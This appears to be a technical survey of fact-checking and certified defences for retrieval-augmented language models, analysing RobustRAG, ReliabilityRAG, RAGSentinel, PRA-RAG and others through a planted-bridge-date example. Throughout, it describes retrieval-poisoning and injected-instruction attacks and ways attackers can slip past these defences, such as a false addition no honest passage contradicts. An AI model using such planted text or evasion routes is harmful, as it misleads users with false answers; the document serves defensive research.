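The theorem takes the context as given. Every check determines what holds under ctx, and nothing in the method tests whether ctx is true. Suppose the system took its context from retrieved pages, and an attacker planted one saying that an approved network address counts as two layers of authentication. An oracle that made no mistakes would then accept a formula requiring only an approved address, so the selection would be safe relative to the planted page but unsafe in reality.

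Contradictory pages cause a different problem. If one passage in the context gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened and another gives 1952, no situation satisfies ctx, so every check holds. The downward search can then go all the way to True, a formula that every situation satisfies, even if the oracle makes no errors.

### Proofs without a formal language

Natural logic avoids formulas and works directly on sentences, replacing one phrase with another and recording how the two are related. *QA-NatVer* (2023) argues that this is preferable because translation into a formal language is error-prone and non-experts find the results hard to read.

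*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) presents a fact-checker built on this idea. It goes through the claim from left to right, replaces each phrase with one from the evidence, and labels each replacement with a relation. For example, *equivalence* means that the two phrases mean the same, *alternation* that they cannot both apply, and *independence* that neither settles whether the other applies. A table of rules, called a finite automaton, then turns the sequence of labels into a verdict. In one example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel, so the label is alternation and the automaton ends at "refuted".

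The proof ProoFVer displays fully determines its verdict, since anyone who has the labels can rerun the automaton and get the same result. The explanation therefore cannot differ from the actual reason for the verdict. People with no knowledge of natural logic correctly predicted ProoFVer's decisions 82% of the time from its proofs, compared with 69% from the evidence alone.

But a trained language model chooses the phrases and labels, and it learned from examples that Krishna and colleagues generated with hand-written rules and dictionaries. It could label "by 1952" and "in 1952" as equivalent, and the automaton would then compute a wrong verdict even though it applied its rules correctly. A reader has a better chance of noticing such a misreading in a label than in a formula.

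The same labels can show that evidence is missing. The system in *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) keeps retrieving documents as long as any part of the claim carries the independence label. For the claim that an Iraqi comedian hosted an awards ceremony, a page that names Seth Meyers as the host doesn't establish whether he is an Iraqi comedian, so the system looks for a page about Meyers.

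### Taking the numbers from filed data

Translation is easier when the evidence is already structured. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks numerical answers about company accounts. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its meaning, period and unit. VeriFin takes the figures from these tags. It takes the calculation from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, and never from the answer being checked. If it cannot establish a figure or a calculation, it abstains.

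One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, and the filing's structure shows that the total is their sum. VeriFin computes v̂ = 62,151 and accepts an answer v only if

|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

where τ allows for rounding, here half a million dollars.

Hall and colleagues tested answers from six language models on three sets of questions, and VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the total number of questions in the largest set. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 92 of those questions incorrectly. VeriFin rejected all 92 answers, while the other checking methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them. Even with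 no errors in 92 cases, VeriFin's actual false-pass rate could still be about 3%.

Stricter checking did not always mean accepting fewer correct answers. When Qwen3-30B wrote the answers, VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones, while a language-model judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones. But the 600 questions suited VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same XBRL relationships that it uses. On 67 questions from another collection, VeriFin abstained on 12 to 34, depending on the model.

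VeriFin's errors still came from translation. It rejected 46 of Haiku's correct answers on the 600 questions. Hall and colleagues trace some of its wrong rejections to misread periods. For example, the system compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. The same mistake could let a wrong answer through if the answering model also used the 2026 figure. *FinVerify* (2026), a paper on a later system for financial claims, warns of "false assurance" and adds that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion".

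VeriFin avoids planted pages by reading only the filing that the question concerns. Its results therefore depend on the filing really coming from the company and on the company having reported correctly. The bridge question has no such filing, unless the county archive publishes opening dates as structured, signed records.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Systems that check an answer claim by claim first split it into shorter texts, which is also a kind of translation and can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system splits "The bridge opened in 1932, after the old ferry sank" into "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The old ferry sank". The split drops the word "after", so if the ferry sank in 1935, both claims are true and the passages may entail both, but the answer is false.

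The condition for a safe split is the same as for a claim's formula. The claims c₁ to cₙ must together say at least as much as the answer:

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⊨ answer

If they express more, the checker may reject a good answer but will not approve a bad one. A language model could check whether this condition holds, but that is another entailment check without a bound on its errors.

Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They point out that even a claim that makes sense on its own may not specify its period, population or measure. As a first step, they suggest stating the criterion in natural logic and testing existing splitting methods against it. Until someone does this, a guarantee about the separate claims doesn't automatically extend to the whole answer.

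### Entailed but misleading

Even with perfect translation and true evidence, an answer can leave readers with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, start from a single fact, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%". In classical logic, this entails all of the following:

| Entailed statement | What people tend to infer |
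|---|---|
| "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." | Other countries may face the increase. |
| The original sentence stated twice, joined by "and" | There will be two increases. |
| "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." | If rates decrease, tariffs will not go up. |

The original fact supports none of these inferences. Similarly, in the bridge example, "The bridge opened in 1932 or 1952" is true, and both the genuine and the planted passages entail it. A solver would correctly approve the statement, but the attacker would have made a settled date look doubtful.

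One objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer plain falsehoods to logical constructions. Chan and colleagues reply that an automated system trained to get past a logic filter could learn to produce such sentences. The system could show users the proof and let them judge, but many won't read it or notice the problem. Adding a second test is also difficult, because many reasonable inferences are invalid in formal logic. For example, people told that a central bank may raise rates reasonably infer that it may not, and a strict filter would reject that inference.

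Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model to list what readers would infer from a claim and then checking each inference with logic. The claim's score would fall with every inference that the evidence doesn't support. Their paper argues for this method but doesn't test it, and nobody has put a limit on how many inferences the model could miss. Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods, though they think it is weaker for arithmetic claims, such as those that VeriFin checks.

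## Certified answers from passages read in isolation

Neither an entailment checker nor a logic solver can choose between contradictory passages, but a system can count the passages on each side, which works if the attacker controls only a few. Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, uses this idea to compute certificates for some test questions.

### Isolating the passages

A standard RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a planted passage can affect how the model treats the others. In one test, Xiang and colleagues planted one passage among ten, containing an instruction to output a wrong answer they had chosen. Llama-2-7B gave the chosen answer for 97% of questions from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about the news.

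RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, or reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A planted passage can change only the answer drawn from it, so k′ planted passages corrupt at most k′ answers. RobustRAG must then combine the answers in a way that limits the effect of the corrupted ones.

The system can also read passages in small groups. Larger groups let the model use more passages at once, but one planted passage can then corrupt a whole group. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and two planted passages can corrupt two of them, so the uncorrupted groups are no longer a majority. If all ten passages are in one group, the system is ordinary RAG.

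Xiang and colleagues define robustness separately for each question. Let P be the k passages that the search would return without an attack, and let 𝒜(P, k′) be the set of all lists that an attacker could produce by injecting k′ passages, with any wording and at any rank. Let a be the reference answer, which the testers know to be correct, and let M be a function that scores a response against it. The defence has **τ-robustness** on the question if

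M(response to P′, a) ≥ τ for every P′ in 𝒜(P, k′)

For short answers, M is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. So τ = 1 means the response is correct under every attack in the set. The average of τ over a test set is the *certifiable accuracy*. This scoring is a little generous, since "1932 or possibly 1952" would count as correct.

The set 𝒜(P, k′) is infinite because the attacker can write anything, so nobody can test every list in it. A certificate has to show that all these lists lead to a small number of possible responses.

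### Counting votes

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because each passage's answer is a vote and "I don't know" is no vote. Injecting k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages and leaves the other k − k′ unchanged. Suppose that, among those remaining honest passages, the leading answer has w votes and some other answer has r. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the other answer and cannot remove any from the leader. If

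w − r > k′

then w > r + k′, so the leader still wins. This holds for every other answer, including ones that no honest passage gives. The certificate sets τ to 1 if the leader matches the reference answer. A lead of exactly k′ isn't enough, because the attacker could force a tie.

In the bridge example, six of the eight honest passages give 1932, one gives 1923 and one is irrelevant. The lead is five votes, which is more than two, so the certificate holds for k′ = 2. The attacker's best option is to plant two more passages with 1923. Even then, 1932 would win by six to three.

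If an attacker rewrites k′ of the original ten passages, the lead among those ten before the attack must exceed 2k′, because each rewritten passage can reduce it by two.

### What the received votes reveal

A user doesn't know which eight passages are honest, so they have to count all ten. That gives six votes for 1932 and two for 1952, a lead of four. What that lead implies depends on what the user wants to know.

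Suppose first that the user wants to know which answer leads among the honest passages received. Let v₁ and v₂ be the received votes for the leader and for another answer, and let h₁ and h₂ be the honest votes among them. At most k′ of the leader's votes are planted, so h₁ ≥ v₁ − k′. The other answer cannot have more honest votes than total votes, so h₂ ≤ v₂. Therefore

h₁ − h₂ ≥ (v₁ − v₂) − k′

If an answer leads by more than k′ among the received passages, it must also lead among the honest ones. In the bridge example, 4 − 2 = 2, so 1932 leads among the honest passages even if both planted passages give 1932.

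The user might also ask what the system would have answered without the attack. The planted passages may have displaced k′ honest ones that supported the other answer, and restoring them could reduce the lead by another k′. The lead among the received passages must therefore exceed 2k′ to guarantee the same answer. Here both are 4, so the condition fails. In the worst case, two of the six passages giving 1932 are planted and displaced two honest passages giving 1952, so the original ten would have been tied at four votes each.

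| Votes counted | What the lead has to show | Lead needed | Lead in the bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight honest passages | no attack within the budget changes the winner | more than 2 | 5 |
| ten received passages | the winner also leads among the honest passages received | more than 2 | 4 |
| ten received passages | the winner would also have won without the attack | more than 4 | 4 |

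The stricter threshold also appears in work on corrupted training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a 2020 method that splits a training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models. In this report's notation, k′ changes to the training set cannot alter the result if the winner leads by at least 2k′ + 1 votes. As with the received passages, the method does not assume that the data were initially clean.

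None of these leads establishes that the bridge opened in 1932. To conclude that, the user must also assume that the leading answer among the honest passages is true. Each vote is a language model's reading of a passage, so misreadings of honest passages count against the correct answer just as errors in those passages do.

### Combining answers in free text

A vote count requires a program to recognise when two answers are the same. "In May 1932" and "It opened in 1932" agree on the year but not on the wording. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for free text. The first, keyword aggregation, works as follows:

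1. Extract the informative words and phrases from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer. A planted passage gains nothing by repeating "1952" fifty times.
2. Add up the counts over all the answers. Let n be the number of answers other than "I don't know".
3. Keep the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where the designer chooses α and β.
4. Sort these keywords alphabetically and ask the model to answer the question from them, without showing it any passages.

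The certificate starts from the k − k′ honest passages that remain under any attack. The attacker decides how many planted passages, j, produce an answer instead of "I don't know", which changes the threshold to μ′ = min(α(n + j), β). For each j from 0 to k′, a keyword with an honest count of c falls into one of three groups:

- **Always kept:** c ≥ μ′. The attacker cannot lower an honest count.
- **Never kept:** c < μ′ − j. Even j more mentions are too few.
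- **Under the attacker's control:** μ′ − j ≤ c < μ′. The attacker can add the keyword to planted passages or leave it out.

The procedure runs the model on every set of keywords that could result and takes the worst score as τ. This works because the model always chooses its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same keywords always produce the same response. If the attacker controls more than about 15 keywords, there are too many sets to test, and the procedure returns τ = 0.

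For the bridge, suppose that α = 0.4, β = 4 and every answer is just a year. Seven of the eight honest passages give a year, so n = 7. If both planted passages also give one, μ′ = min(0.4 × 9, 4) = 3.6. The keyword "1932" has a count of six, so it is always kept. "1923" has a count of one, which is below 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so it is never kept, and neither is a new keyword such as "1952". The result is the same if one or both planted passages produce "I don't know". The model therefore receives only "1932" in the last step, whatever the attacker writes.

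If five honest passages had given 1932 and two had given 1923, the attacker could decide whether "1923" reached the model. Two planted passages could raise its count to four, above the threshold. The certificate would then hold only if the model answered correctly both from "1932" alone and from "1923" and "1932" together.

Lower thresholds keep more useful words but are easier to attack. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues mostly used α = 0.2 and β = 3, with one planted passage. In the bridge example, these values give μ′ = 1.8, so two planted passages are enough to get "1952" into the model's prompt.

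This suggests that the published procedure is missing a condition. It considers only keywords from honest answers, but if μ′ ≤ j, the attacker can insert a keyword that none of those answers contains. With α = 0.2 and one planted passage, μ′ ≤ j whenever four or fewer honest passages produce an answer. Unless the software checks for this case separately, the certified figures for keyword aggregation may be somewhat too high.

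#### Combining probabilities

Decoding aggregation, the second method, combines predictions from the passages for each token of the response. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a chosen threshold η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence.

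A probability lies between 0 and 1, so each planted passage adds at most 1 to any total, and k′ of them can change A − B by at most k′. Here A and B come from the honest passages alone:

| Gap between the top two tokens | What the system can write |
|---|---|
| A − B > η + k′ | only the top token |
| \|η − k′\| < A − B ≤ η + k′ | the top token or the one chosen without passages |
| 0 < A − B ≤ η − k′ | only the token chosen without passages |
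| anything else | possibly a token of the attacker's choice, so the certificate fails |

Suppose six honest passages each give "1932" a probability of 0.9 and a seventh gives "1923" the same probability. If we ignore small probabilities, A = 5.4 and B = 0.9. With η = 0 and k′ = 2, the gap of 4.5 is large enough to guarantee "1932".

In the second row of the table, the certificate has to cover both possibilities, so the number of responses can double at each token. For some tests on longer texts, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 responses instead of all of them. They mark these figures as approximations because the worst response may not be in the sample.

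Neither method ensures that the passages support the final answer. A model that writes from a list of keywords may join words from different passages into a claim that no single passage entails. The defence proposed by Shen and colleagues keeps the separate answers but checks them for contradictions instead of counting keywords.

### A certificate for a test set

RobustRAG uses one procedure to answer questions and another to compute certificates. The answering procedure can run on any retrieved passages, but the certification procedure needs the reference answer and the passages that an attack-free search would return. A deployed system has neither, so it cannot compute certificates for its answers.

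The published certificate therefore measures a system on a test set and does not certify that a live answer is true. An operator could run the procedure without a reference answer and treat the received passages as clean, but that would only show that *further* planted passages can't change the answer. Suppose the search for an obscure footbridge returns three planted passages giving 1952, all near the top, and seven irrelevant ones. Because 1952 leads by three, which is more than two, the procedure would certify it as stable against two more planted passages.

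Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question set, with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage (k = 10, k′ = 1). The table shows some of their results.

| Questions and method | Model | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | Mistral-7B | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | Mistral-7B | 71% | 38% |
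| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, decoding | Mistral-7B | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers, keywords | Mistral-7B | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answers, decoding | Llama-2-7B | 53% | 36% |

Without the defence, Mistral-7B answered 69% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, and none of those answers had a certificate. So the defence did not reduce this model's accuracy, although it lowered GPT-3.5's by nine percentage points on the same questions. Certificates were much more common for multiple-choice questions, where votes are easy to compare.

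Under each of the two attacks Xiang and colleagues tried, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation still answered 72% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly. If the certificates are valid, the share it would answer correctly under every possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains power. On multiple-choice questions, certifiable accuracy stayed above 50% with three planted passages out of ten but fell to zero with five. Letting the attacker rewrite one existing passage instead of injecting one lowered certifiable accuracy on these questions from 71% to 59%. On the short RealtimeQA questions, the same change lowered it from 38% to 28% for the keyword method and from 37% to 23% for the decoding method.

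Xiang and colleagues also certified short biographies, using GPT-3.5 to score each one against a reference text written by GPT-4. Those certificates guarantee a minimum score from GPT-3.5, which could be wrong about the facts.

### Later tests

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested RobustRAG on somewhat newer models. It measured how often particular attacks succeeded and did not compute certificates, so its results do not update the 38%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with ten passages, one of them planted and written to rank highly and support a chosen wrong answer.

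| Question set | Correct without an attack: no defence | Correct without an attack: RobustRAG | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78% | 67% | 38% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 76% | 55% | 51% | 23% |
| MS-MARCO | 86% | 79% | 32% | 6% |

RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions often depend on two paragraphs. This fits a criticism in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) that such defences work only if the retriever finds many useful passages and each can answer the question on its own. Xiang and colleagues limited their work to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. Each set in the retest had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

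Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the model. With one of eight passages planted, RobustRAG held attack success on Natural Questions to 9% for Mistral-7B and 8% for Vicuna-7B. It did not reduce Mistral-7B's accuracy on clean passages, but it lowered Vicuna-7B's from 67% to 48%.

Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to run as an undefended system, but in Quan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it took about six times as long.

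All these models are small by current standards. A stronger model would presumably misread fewer passages and so produce larger leads. But it would not change how large a lead the proofs require, or supply honest passages the retriever missed.

### Bounding movement in embedding space

Tan and colleagues' own defence, PRA-RAG, reduces the number of model calls by combining passages before the model answers. It works with embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text:

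1. Form every subset of n passages from those retrieved. The default is subsets of three from eight passages, which gives 56 subsets.
2. Represent each subset by joining the embeddings of its passages into one long vector.
3. Choose the subset whose vector is the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of all the subset vectors.
4. Average the embeddings of the chosen passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and pass the result to the model.

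The theorem limits how far an attack can move the chosen centre. Let F(X) be the centre without an attack and F(X′) the centre with one. Let R be a radius large enough that the ball around F(X) still contains more than half of the subset vectors after any attack within the budget. Then

angle between F(X) and F(X′) ≤ 2R

The proof uses a ball of radius R around F(X) and the smallest majority ball around F(X′), whose radius is at most R. Each contains more than half of the vectors, so they share at least one. That vector is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, and the approximation that Tan and colleagues use raises the bound to three times an estimated radius.

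This bound doesn't determine the answer. Sentences that differ only in a date usually have similar embeddings, so a small movement could turn 1932 into 1952. The reported bounds are also large, averaging between 0.84 and 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees) under attack, depending on the model and the questions. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero.

Most subsets must also contain only honest passages, which is harder to achieve than having mostly honest passages. In the bridge example, eight of the ten passages are honest, but only 56 of the 120 possible subsets of three contain no planted passage, so the condition fails. It holds for pairs, since 28 of the 45 contain only honest passages.

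Even with a clean majority, the chosen subset may contain a planted passage. To rule this out, Tan and colleagues assume a gap between the vectors of clean subsets and those of all the others. They acknowledge that no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice without such a gap. When there are more than 200 subsets, the system examines only a random sample. Their proof for this case shows that sampling is unlikely to overestimate the radius, but the upper bound on movement is valid only if the radius is not *underestimated*.

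With one of eight passages planted, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded on 1% of questions from Natural Questions under PRA-RAG, compared with 9% under RobustRAG, and the two methods had similar accuracy. In the main tests of PRA-RAG on six models, including GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time.

### Filtering with a hidden encoder

Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, tries to remove the planted passages and then gives the rest to the model together. A separate language model, the surrogate encoder, reads the question alone and then with each passage. The change in the encoder's internal state gives one vector per passage. RAGSentinel subtracts the average of these vectors to remove what all the passages have in common, such as the topic.

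It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, which a minority of outliers cannot move arbitrarily far. It scores each passage by how much its vector's direction differs from those of the median and its nearest neighbours. It gives the model at most half of the passages, choosing those closest to the consensus.

The filtering theorem has three assumptions:

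- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
- The honest passages' vectors are close together, and their average is not too close to zero.
- Every planted passage's vector differs in direction from every honest one by at least a fixed margin.

If the gap between honest and planted scores is also large enough, the model receives k/2 passages (rounded up), all of them honest. The central step of the proof shows that the attacker can't move the median far. If Δ is the largest distance between two honest vectors, the median lies within

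kΔ / (k − 2k′)

of the honest average. For the bridge, with k = 10 and k′ = 2, this is about 1.7Δ.

The theorem also requires the honest average to be longer than this distance, 1.67Δ, which is demanding. After the system subtracts the overall average, all ten vectors add up to zero, so the average of the two planted vectors must be four times as long as the average of the eight honest ones and point the opposite way. The gap between the two averages is therefore five times the length of the honest average, and must exceed 5 × 1.67Δ, or about 8.3Δ. This means the two averages must be more than eight times as far apart as the two most different honest passages. That seems unlikely in the bridge example, where the honest passages include a wrong date and an irrelevant page.

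Quan and colleagues present the separation assumption as describing when the method should work, not as a property of all false documents. Their experiments measure attack success and filtering accuracy, not how often the theorem's conditions hold. With one planted passage out of ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time across three models and three question sets. With four planted, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, so an honest majority of passages is not enough for this defence.

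RAGSentinel also assumes that the attacker has no access to the encoder, whereas Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. An attacker who could query the encoder might write passages that violate the separation assumption, and Quan and colleagues leave this case open. They tested attackers who knew the algorithm and used their own encoder to choose the most promising of 50 planted passages. These attacks rarely succeeded, even though that encoder, BGE-M3, was also the defence's default. However, choosing among 50 finished passages is a much weaker attack than optimising the wording against the encoder.

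### Voting inside the retriever

RobustRAG, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel start from the retrieved passages and need a limit on how many are planted. Pathmanathan and colleagues' RAGPart works earlier, defending the search itself against attackers who add text to a document to make it rank highly for a question.

RAGPart divides each document into N fragments and computes an embedding for each one. For every combination of s fragments, it averages their embeddings and runs a separate search. The documents that appear most often in the results go to the language model. With five fragments in combinations of three, this takes ten searches.

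Suppose that two of a document's five fragments contain the attacker's text. Nine of the ten combinations include at least one of them. Pathmanathan and colleagues suppose that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, so that a combination becomes harmful only if it contains two. Just three combinations do, which is less than half. In general, with n_p poisoned fragments, their condition for one such document is

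C(N, s) − C(N − n_p, s) − n_p · C(N − n_p, s − 1) < ½ C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The left-hand side counts the combinations with at least two poisoned fragments. The supposition that one poisoned fragment does no harm is not a theorem, though in tests on four retrievers RAGPart did reduce the share of questions for which a poisoned document was retrieved.

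The original voting guarantee also covers only a single winner, but a retriever returns a list. A poisoned document that never ranks first can still appear in enough lists to be selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that returning only one document would restore the guarantee but could make the system much less useful. RobustRAG also needs several documents, because it counts agreement among the responses to each.

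An attacker who writes a whole page controls all of its fragments, so the condition fails. The attacker also doesn't need special text to make the page rank highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which is plainly relevant to a question about France's capital. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such documents. The planted pages about the bridge are of this kind, so RAGPart sets no upper limit on k′ for them, and RobustRAG's certificate still has to assume a limit.

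## Finding an honest majority with contradiction checks

RobustRAG counts answers or keywords, so it works best when answers are short. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses an NLI model to judge whether two answers contradict each other, whatever their wording. Its guarantee is a theorem stated in terms of the NLI model's error rates, so it depends on how accurate the entailment checker is.

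### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG works as follows:

1. **Answer from each passage alone.** This step is the same as in RobustRAG. The system discards any passage that produces "I don't know".
2. **Test every pair of answers.** If the NLI model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that two answers contradict each other, the system treats them as contradictory.
3. **Draw a contradiction graph.** Each passage is a point, and a line joins two passages whose answers contradict each other.
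4. **Find the largest set of passages with no lines between them.** Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set. With 20 passages there are about a million subsets, and an ordinary computer can check them all in milliseconds.
5. **Break ties by rank.** If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages.
6. **Answer from the chosen passages.** The model reads the full text of these passages together and writes the final answer.

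In the bridge example, the system discards the irrelevant passage and compares the answers from the other nine. Six passages give 1932, two planted passages give 1952, and one honest passage misprints the date as 1923. Any two passages with different dates contradict each other, so the largest set without a contradiction is the six that give 1932. The model never receives the passages that give 1952.

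Shen and colleagues illustrate the tie-break with five documents about the best-selling smartphone, the last two of them planted. Two sets of three have no contradictions. One contains the three honest documents, and the other contains the top two honest documents and the planted one in fifth place. The second set exists only because the graph has no lines between the planted document and the top two, so the checker must have missed those contradictions. The tie-break by rank selects the honest set, but it would have selected the other set if the planted document had ranked third and the last honest one fifth.

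The guarantee is about the chosen set. Shen and colleagues call the method λ-robust if, with probability λ, the set contains no planted passages.

### The proof for a checker that makes no errors

Suppose fewer than half of the passages are planted, no two honest answers contradict each other, and every planted answer contradicts every honest one. If the NLI model detects exactly these contradictions, the chosen set consists of all the honest passages and nothing else.

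The honest passages don't contradict each other, and there are more than k/2 of them. A contradiction-free set that includes a planted passage cannot include any honest one, because the two would contradict each other. Such a set contains only planted passages, so it has fewer than k/2. The honest passages are therefore the unique largest contradiction-free set.

The bridge example does not meet the second assumption, since 1923 and 1932 are both honest answers. The method still works there because six passages agree on 1932, while any set with a planted 1952 has at most two members. But the attacker could plant 1923 instead, and the two planted passages would then form a set of three with the misprint. In general, the correct answer is sure to win only if c > h + k′, the same condition as for counting votes. Checking for contradictions helps recognise agreement between differently worded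 answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of correct passages needed.

### Allowing for errors

Theorem 1 allows the NLI model to make two kinds of error. Let ε₁ be the highest probability that it reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the highest probability that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest passages. The conditions are:

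- k′ ≤ k/5
- ε₁ < μ/m
- ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the probability that the chosen set contains no planted passage is at least

1 − e^(−O(k))

The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as k grows. The theorem holds however the NLI model compares two planted answers, because the proof covers the worst case, in which they never contradict each other.

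The constant μ is the largest share of honest passages that can be lost to false contradictions without invalidating the proof. A larger μ permits more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. The table shows the limits for μ = 0.25, with the last column not yet divided by 1 + δ.

| Passages (k) | Planted (k′) | Limit on false contradictions (ε₁) | Limit on missed contradictions (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
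| 10 | 2 | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 25.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.6% | 26.7% |

The first limit becomes stricter as k grows because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of passages. Eight honest passages form 28 pairs, and forty form 780. The proof also needs the factor 1 + δ for the exponential decrease, and with δ = 0.5 this factor lowers the 23% limit to about 15%.

The NLI model's published error rates, about 9% on ordinary pairs and 30% on adversarial ones, exceed both limits for ten passages. However, these rates are not directly comparable to the limits, because they include confusion between "entails" and "neutral", which does no harm here, and because the pairs are general sentences rather than answers to one question. To find out whether the theorem applies, someone would have to measure ε₁ and ε₂ on isolated answers, with an attacker writing some of the passages.

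#### Where the probability comes from

The proof shows that two kinds of failure are unlikely. With ten passages and μ = 0.25, it allows for the loss of two of the eight honest passages to false contradictions, which leaves six.

The first failure occurs when every set of six honest passages contains a contradiction. Removing one passage is enough to eliminate any one false contradiction, so this failure requires at least three false contradictions among the 28 pairs. If errors are independent and occur at the 3.1% limit, the chance of three or more is about 5.6%.

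The second failure is that a set of six passages in which the NLI model finds no contradictions includes a planted one. A planted passage fits with five particular honest ones only if the model misses all five contradictions, which has a probability of 0.23⁵, or about 0.06%. There are 112 ways to choose one planted and five honest passages, so the chance that any of these sets passes is at most about 7.2%. Sets with both planted passages add less than 0.1%.

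Together, these figures limit the chance of failure to about 13% for ten passages. The proof's general formula gives a much weaker bound, e^(−μ(m−1)/6) for the first failure alone, which is 75% for ten passages and drops below 1% only at around 140. Shen and colleagues give k ≥ 15 as an example of "large k" when μ = 0.25, but that is only what one step of the proof requires. Their main tests use ten passages.

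They also simulated smaller numbers of passages, drawing 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. The chance that any largest set contained a planted passage stayed near zero until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were planted. These error rates are too high for the theorem to apply at any value of μ, so the method may tolerate more errors than the theorem guarantees. But the simulations, like the proof, assume that all errors are independent.

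#### Errors that are not independent

Shen and colleagues state the independence assumption in their appendix, at the start of the proof, but don't list it among the theorem's conditions. The assumption is hard to justify even without an attacker. In the bridge example, the six correct passages all produce the answer "1932", so comparing a planted answer with each of them means running the NLI model on the same input six times and getting the same result each time.

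If the checker misses one contradiction, it therefore misses all six, and the planted passage ends up in a set of seven. The chance that a planted passage passes the check against five honest ones is then 23% instead of 0.06%. An attacker who tries many wordings can raise that chance further. A theorem covering this attacker would need to limit the chance that the checker finds no contradiction between a planted answer and *many* honest answers at once, however the planted answer is worded.

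#### How many passages count

In the theorem, k counts only relevant passages. In the bridge example, the system discards the one irrelevant passage, and two of the remaining nine are planted. That is 22%, slightly more than the one-fifth the theorem allows, but the method still chooses the right set.

The shortage can be much worse in practice. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 19 to 31% of the passages retrieved from Google Search contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question set, or about two or three passages in ten. Some of the others may have given the answer in different words, but with only three relevant honest passages, one planted passage makes up a quarter of the relevant ones.

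### A false addition that nobody contradicts

Suppose the attacker keeps the correct opening date but adds a false claim. Both planted passages say, "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed to traffic in 2019", though the bridge is still open. When asked for the opening year, the model answers "1932" from each of them. The NLI model correctly finds no contradiction between these answers and the other six correct answers, so the largest set now has eight members, two of them planted.

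If the final answer is only a year, the user still gets the right one. But the model reads the full text of the chosen passages, so it may add that the bridge has closed. An entailment checker would pass that statement because two passages entail it. Asking for a short history of the bridge would help only if an honest passage says that the bridge is open, because an account that omits the closure doesn't contradict one that includes it.

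The result is worse if someone asks when the bridge closed. The eight honest passages don't mention a closure, so the model answers "I don't know" for each, and the system discards them. That leaves only the two planted passages, which agree with each other.

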